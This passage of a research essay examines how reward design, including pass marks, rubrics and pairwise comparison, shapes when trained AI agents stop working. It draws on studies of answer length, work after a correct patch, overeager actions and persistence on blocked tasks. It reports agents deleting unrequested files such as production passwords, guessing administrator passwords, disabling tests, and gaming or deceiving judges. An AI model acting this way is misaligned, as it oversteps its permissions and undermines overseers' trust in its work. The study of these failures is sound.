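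The project proves that, in tasks that end after a finite number of steps, an agent with a correct model of its surroundings can hit any target between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. The simplest method is to maximize the total with some probability and otherwise minimize it, but this could be disastrous. An agent told to restore the earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

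SatisfIA's own algorithm picks milder actions. At each step it chooses one action whose expected result is at or below the target and another whose expected result is at or above it. It picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target, and passes an adjusted target to the next step. In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market and buy either three or six apples. To get five on average, it buys six with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3.

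Many different policies can hit the same target, but usually only one or a few reach the maximum. The designer can therefore choose, among those that hit the target, policies that change little in the world or behave predictably. For a memo, that could mean choosing the policy that uses the fewest tools.

An average is a poor standard for a single deliverable, though, because an excellent memo for one client doesn't make up for a useless one for another. The designer can target a probability of acceptance instead. But if the target is exactly 95% and the agent's memo has a 99% chance of acceptance, the agent must hand in something hopeless about 4% of the time. The project also allows a range of acceptable values, such as 95% to 99%, which removes this problem.

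SatisfIA assumes that the decision rule is written by programmers rather than learned in training. This excludes agents that consist of a single trained network, as many language model agents largely do. A developer could still put such a rule in the program that runs the model and controls when it submits work.

### What a bar can cost

If the pass mark is too low, the agent has no incentive to do better than it requires. A rubric also gives no reward for qualities it doesn't list, so if the client forgot to ask for this year's figures, a memo with old ones passes. Even QUEST's developers accepted work slightly below their own reference, setting a minimum raw score of 0.475 when they chose reports for the policy to imitate.

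An agent can also meet the criteria without doing what the client wanted. Suppose a QUEST report matches the reference and has 20 citations, two of which don't support their claims. The agent can earn the full reward by finding better sources or by deleting the two citations. Deleting them is less work, but the reader may lose useful information. Jia and colleagues warn in their paper on comparative rubrics that weighted scores can still be gamed this way, and they use pass-or-fail checks partly to guard against it.

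Agents can also game comparisons, but a pass mark changes the incentive. Once an agent has fooled the judge into passing its memo, it gains nothing from further deception, whereas under the raw score each additional deception may increase its reward. However, a memo that passes by deception gets the same reward as one that deserves to pass, so the agent has no reason to replace it.

The effect that may matter most to developers is that a pass mark can limit what the policy learns. Once every draft in a group passes, the group provides no training signal, and the policy stops improving at work that a more demanding client might need. An agent trained with a pass mark of 0.8 may never learn to make charts if its drafts pass without them. The developer could set different pass marks for different tasks and tell the agent which one applies, so that it learns to make charts for investors and leave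 them out of quick briefings.

She could also raise the pass mark whenever most drafts pass, which keeps the policy learning. If she stops at a level that clients need, the pass mark still has an upper limit. If she raises it every time the policy catches up, the agent is again like a competitor whose rivals improve as fast as it does.

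## What is known about when trained agents stop

Researchers have measured several kinds of excess in trained models: answers that are too long, steps taken after a patch already works, actions nobody requested, and continued work on tasks an agent can't finish. Comparative reward could contribute to any of these, but so could the judge's taste, the agent's instructions, or the program that runs the agent.

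### Longer answers

Training affects when a language model ends an answer, and the simplest measure of this is answer length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B, a small Meta model, on Bradley-Terry scores fitted to three collections of preferences. The average length of answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (short pieces of text) for questions in the WebGPT collection, from 203 to 257 for technical questions, and from 59 to 94 for conversational replies. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the rise in reward remained for WebGPT, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical answers.

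They then rewarded length alone. On WebGPT, this reward peaked at 156 tokens and fell for shorter or longer answers. The new policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and beat the starting model's in 56% of comparisons by simulated annotators, while the 230-token answers had won 58%. A reward that fell past a target length therefore achieved almost the same win rate with answers about half as long.

Singhal and colleagues traced most of the growth to the reward models. On WebGPT, the scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. It had learned little from the comparisons except to favour length, and because the raw score has no ceiling, the policy could keep raising its score by writing more. This is the closest measured case of the incentive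 in the three-part claim.

Whether the incentive is to write more or less depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded copy of the other, with no new facts. Three judges preferred the padded answer, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the original, at −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias towards length in any of 21 judges, but it used a single benchmark and warns against generalizing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy solutions to maths problems, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalize them. A policy trained on comparisons by a judge that dislikes wordiness would learn to write less.

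Developers also correct for length directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairwise comparisons with an anchor response. Because their reward model scored longer responses higher, Beam's developers subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the final answer. They also penalized reasoning effort. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, however, that suppressing one bias redirects training towards others. It cites a study in which two common corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

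### Longer answers without pairwise judging

Answers also get longer when rewards don't come from pairwise comparisons. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) trained policies on rubric scores. Ordinary GRPO made the typical answer from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, 133.7% longer. The paper's own method, which draws on a statistical theory of test questions, made it 21.7% longer. The two versions scored within 0.1 points of each other on average on two other sets of questions, so the extra length brought almost no benefit there. A rubric can reward length because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.

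An experiment on audio reasoning makes it less likely that the growth in answer length comes from GRPO's comparison of each answer with its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) used this comparison with two different rewards. Ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward drove answers towards zero length. The paper's rubric-based reward, without its length penalty, made them grow until training became unstable.

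The choice of reward model also affects answer length. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used GRPO with four rewards. With one reward model, answers reached the 1,024-token limit by the 60th training step, while the reward from another was not strictly tied to length.

Even an objective pass mark can lengthen answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe models that write needlessly long reasoning because it slightly raises the chance of a correct solution. This is the incentive of an agent that isn't sure it has passed and can check again for free. Their remedy multiplies the reward by

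1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

When α is 1, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.5, one half as long gets 0.67 and one twice as long gets 0.33. A wrong answer gets nothing at any length, so the model can't raise its reward by shortening a wrong answer, as it can when developers subtract a penalty for length. On problems from a 2024 maths competition, the method cut the average answer from 12,885 tokens to 8,760 and raised the score from 41.0 to 44.0. A hard limit of about 4,000 tokens shortened answers further but lowered the score to 32.5.

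With Bradley-Terry scores, this factor can backfire in the same way as discounting. Doubling the length of an average-length memo that scores −3 would raise its reward from −1.5 to −1.

Length growth therefore doesn't require pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison also isn't enough to cause it, since the Writing-Zero policy trained with a pairwise judge wrote shorter texts than the one trained with a single-text reward model.

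### Work after the first correct patch

Length doesn't show whether an agent kept working after its deliverable was good enough, because a long answer may still be unfinished. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured this for coding agents. They saved the patch after every step and later ran each version against the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw. If the patch first passes at step F and the agent stops at step S, the termination lag is S − F, and its share of the run is (S − F)/S.

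The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, all with the same agent software, OpenHands.

| Model | Step of first correct patch | Steps afterwards | Share of run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |

Across the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed in detail, agents spent 48% to 63% of the later steps running tests and other checks, and another 15% to 29% reading files and searching the code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent then broke it and submitted the broken version.

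Much of this work is wasteful only in hindsight, because an agent that can't see the official tests has no way to confirm that its patch passes them. Among runs in which Qwen3-Coder reached a correct patch on SWE-bench Verified, its first edit was correct 82% of the time and its final submission 99% of the time. Submitting after the first edit would have saved many steps but lost about one success in six. For Seed-OSS, another open model, on a harder benchmark, the figures were 38% and 96%, so submitting after the first edit would have lost more than half its successes.

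Termination lag isn't evidence of comparative reward in particular, because an agent trained on a pass mark has the same reason to check its work when extra steps aren't penalized. The models' lags differ almost tenfold on the same tasks, which suggests that training matters, but the study didn't investigate how developers had rewarded the models.

Extra steps also don't necessarily produce a bloated deliverable. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation. The researchers also removed each block of code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch could be removed without making the tests fail, compared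 with about 14% in a developer's. Some unneeded code is therefore normal even without training on pairwise rewards.

That comparison depends on the tests. When Goel and colleagues used a stricter check that also looked for changes in behaviour, the agents did slightly worse than the developers. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code. Stopping runs early barely changed the share of code that was needed, which suggests agents add most of the excess while writing the fix, not while polishing it later.

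The program around a model can also cause unnecessary work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) adds an AI reviewer and an AI critic to a coding agent. On one task, the agent alone wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. When the reviewer and critic were added, the reviewer raised a case that the task hadn't mentioned, the critic didn't rule it out, and the agent wrote a 32-line patch that failed.

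### Actions nobody requested

An agent can also exceed its task by changing things it has no permission to change. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder that contains rubbish, project files and the only copy of some production passwords. The agent only needs to delete the rubbish, so deleting the passwords counts as overeager. The study used fixed rules to check each run's commands and file changes for such actions.

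One study used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing that statement raised the rate of overeager behavior from 0.0% to 17.1% when the underlying model was GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it was Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. These scenarios were hand-picked, and the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set that also varied the wording, files and distractions.

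The larger set has 500 scenarios. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four agent products.

| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the most overeager model in Claude Code and the least overeager in Codex CLI. Its training was the same in both, so the difference must come from features of the products, such as their instructions and when they ask for permission. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rate of overeager behavior with every model. Training may still matter, because the rates for different models in the same product differed by as much as 15.9 points.

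Comparative reward doesn't explain most of this behaviour well. Deleting a password file doesn't make a tidied folder better, and an agent can do it before finishing the task. The behaviour looks more like a mistake about permission than an attempt to raise quality. It overlaps with overwork when an agent keeps acting after the task is finished. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treats permission as ending with the task, so it counts later changes to files or systems as unauthorized.

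### Continuing when blocked

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that couldn't succeed without help. They introduced twelve kinds of fault, such as read-only source code, into 102 solvable software repair tasks. For each fault, they defined what evidence should be enough for an agent to recognize what it can still do. For example, an agent has enough evidence to ask for help once it has seen its edit refused, found that the administrator owns the file and failed to change the permissions.

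Researchers collected 19,371 runs from eight model configurations, each with a limit of 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the fault, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average, but often carried on anyway. The researchers then repeated the runs with an extra tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it.

| After enough evidence | Basic tools | With a tool for asking a person |
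|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Ran out of steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords and disabling tests. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could finish and report that it couldn't verify its work. The new tool also caused a few agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with temporary faults, an agent submitted an empty patch although two retries would have cleared the problem.

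Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training for completion and conclude that such training doesn't by itself teach agents when to stop. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training. The models also differed widely in how often they ran out of steps. The two GPT-5.6 models never did, while the new tool reduced Kimi K2.5's rate by 73 percentage points.

A pass-or-fail reward could easily lead agents to keep working on blocked tasks or try forbidden workarounds. If every run on a blocked task fails, all the runs get the same reward, so group-relative training doesn't favour stopping after 8 steps over stopping after 80. If extra steps aren't penalized and a forbidden workaround has a 1% chance of passing, trying it raises the expected reward by 0.01. Pairwise comparison could work better if the judge preferred a prompt, honest report to a run that never ended,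 much as ArenaRL used tournaments to train research agents to submit an answer.

Two further studies suggest that recognizing when to stop and actually stopping are separate skills. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small models kept searching after judging the results useless. Search-R1, a model trained to search through reinforcement learning on correct answers, hadn't learned to stop either. A reward for success alone can't discourage a model from using every search when searches are free and the deadline is known, because doing so doesn't lower the success rate.

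*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in a simulated physical world and must report when they have finished. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report in only four episodes. An endless incentive to improve doesn't explain this behavior well, because moving around after reaching the goal isn't an attempt to improve the result.

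### User reports and endless loops

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about delegated work. An AI classifier identified 6,623 failures. In 15.4% of these, the agent kept running without making progress; in 9.1%, it used far more resources than the task warranted; and in 4.5%, it stopped too early.

These percentages are shares of reported failures, not estimates of how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often those users had met each kind of failure and how often it appeared on Reddit. The share of complaints that were about stopping and resource use rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers suggest this is because people now delegate larger tasks. The rise may also partly reflect the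 falling share of complaints about ignored instructions.

The most common complaint, that agents make no progress, doesn't fit the comparison argument well. Such an agent doesn't improve its deliverable, so it gains nothing in a comparison unless the judge mistakes activity for quality. Excessive resource use fits better, but the agent may just have chosen an inefficient method. In one report, an agent called an AI model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have been enough.

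Some endless runs are ordinary software faults. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 potentially endless loops in 47 of them. In one project, the program requests a plan from a model and retries whenever it can't parse the reply, with no limit on attempts. All 68 loops lacked an effective limit, and adding one would stop them however the model had been trained. Hou and colleagues excluded cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, so their count doesn't show how many of the Reddit complaints result from such software faults.

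### An experiment that would isolate the reward

None of these studies isolates the effect of reward type on when agents stop. Some compare finished models whose training differs in many ways, some change the software around a model, and others change the reward without measuring work done after the deliverable was good enough. *Tournament-GRPO* comes close to the training set-up needed, since it compares policies trained on single scores, rubric scores and win rates within a group. An experiment on stopping would also need a fixed reference, a pass mark and a record of when each draft first became acceptable.

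It could work as follows:

1. Choose one starting model and one set of tasks, such as market memos with a limit of 100 steps. Clients state what they need in the prompt, and their requirements vary from task to task.
2. Fit one reward model and calculate all four rewards from its scores, so that every agent has the same judge. Use the clients' decisions on sample memos to locate the acceptance bar for each task.
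3. Train several copies of the model on each reward, with different random seeds. Don't divide by the group's spread, which would undo the differences between the rewards. Adjust the KL penalty so that all copies end up about equally far from the starting model.
4. If time runs out, score the latest draft, so that no run needs an arbitrary score for a missing submission.
5. Save the draft after each step and have clients judge the saved drafts later. Then measure the termination lag, S − F, as Cim and colleagues did.

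Each reward should also have a version with a small penalty per step. The predictions below are based on the incentives, assuming that the reference is a memo the client only just accepts and that agents learn exactly what the rewards encourage.

| Reward | What a draft earns | Work after the bar, with a small penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | its score | continues while drafts keep improving |
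| Moving-opponent rank | the share of its group that it beats | continues while drafts keep improving |
| Fixed-reference win rate | its chance of beating the reference memo | continues for a while, then stops |
| Pass mark | 1 if acceptable, 0 if not | stops once it is fairly sure of passing |

Termination lag alone could mislead, since a better agent reaches the bar sooner and has more steps left to waste. A second test avoids this by giving every trained agent the same partly finished memos, some below the bar, some just above it and some far above it. The researchers would count each agent's steps before it submits. Agents that have learned to respond to a bar should do much less work on the acceptable memos, while agents trained on the raw score should keep improving any memo they can.

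In half of these trials, the experimenters should tell the agent whether the client would accept the memo. If agents trained on a pass mark keep checking only when they don't know this, uncertainty explains their extra work. If agents trained on comparisons keep working even when they know the memo is acceptable, the reward is a more likely explanation.

The experiment also needs to check whether the judge favors padding. The researchers could repeat it with a judge that penalizes padding, and ask people whether the later drafts are any better. If the extra work disappears with the new judge, the first judge's preference for padding was the problem, and the lack of a standard for good enough work mattered less.

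Random variation could easily hide a modest effect. In Qu and colleagues' smaller set, one combination of model and product had an overeager rate of 6.6% with one random seed and 21.1% with another, and training adds further randomness. Training five copies for each of the four rewards, with and without a penalty, would take 40 runs, so it would be practical to start with a small model.

The argument that an agent would keep working has five premises, and this experiment mainly tests the fourth, which is about what training reinforces. If the agents trained on the raw score and those trained on rank keep working longest after their work is good enough, that supports the premise. If all four groups stop at about the same point, habits from the starting model probably matter more than the shape of the reward. If the agents trained on a pass mark work just as long until the researchers add a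 penalty for extra work, the lack of a penalty explains more of the overwork than the lack of a pass mark does.
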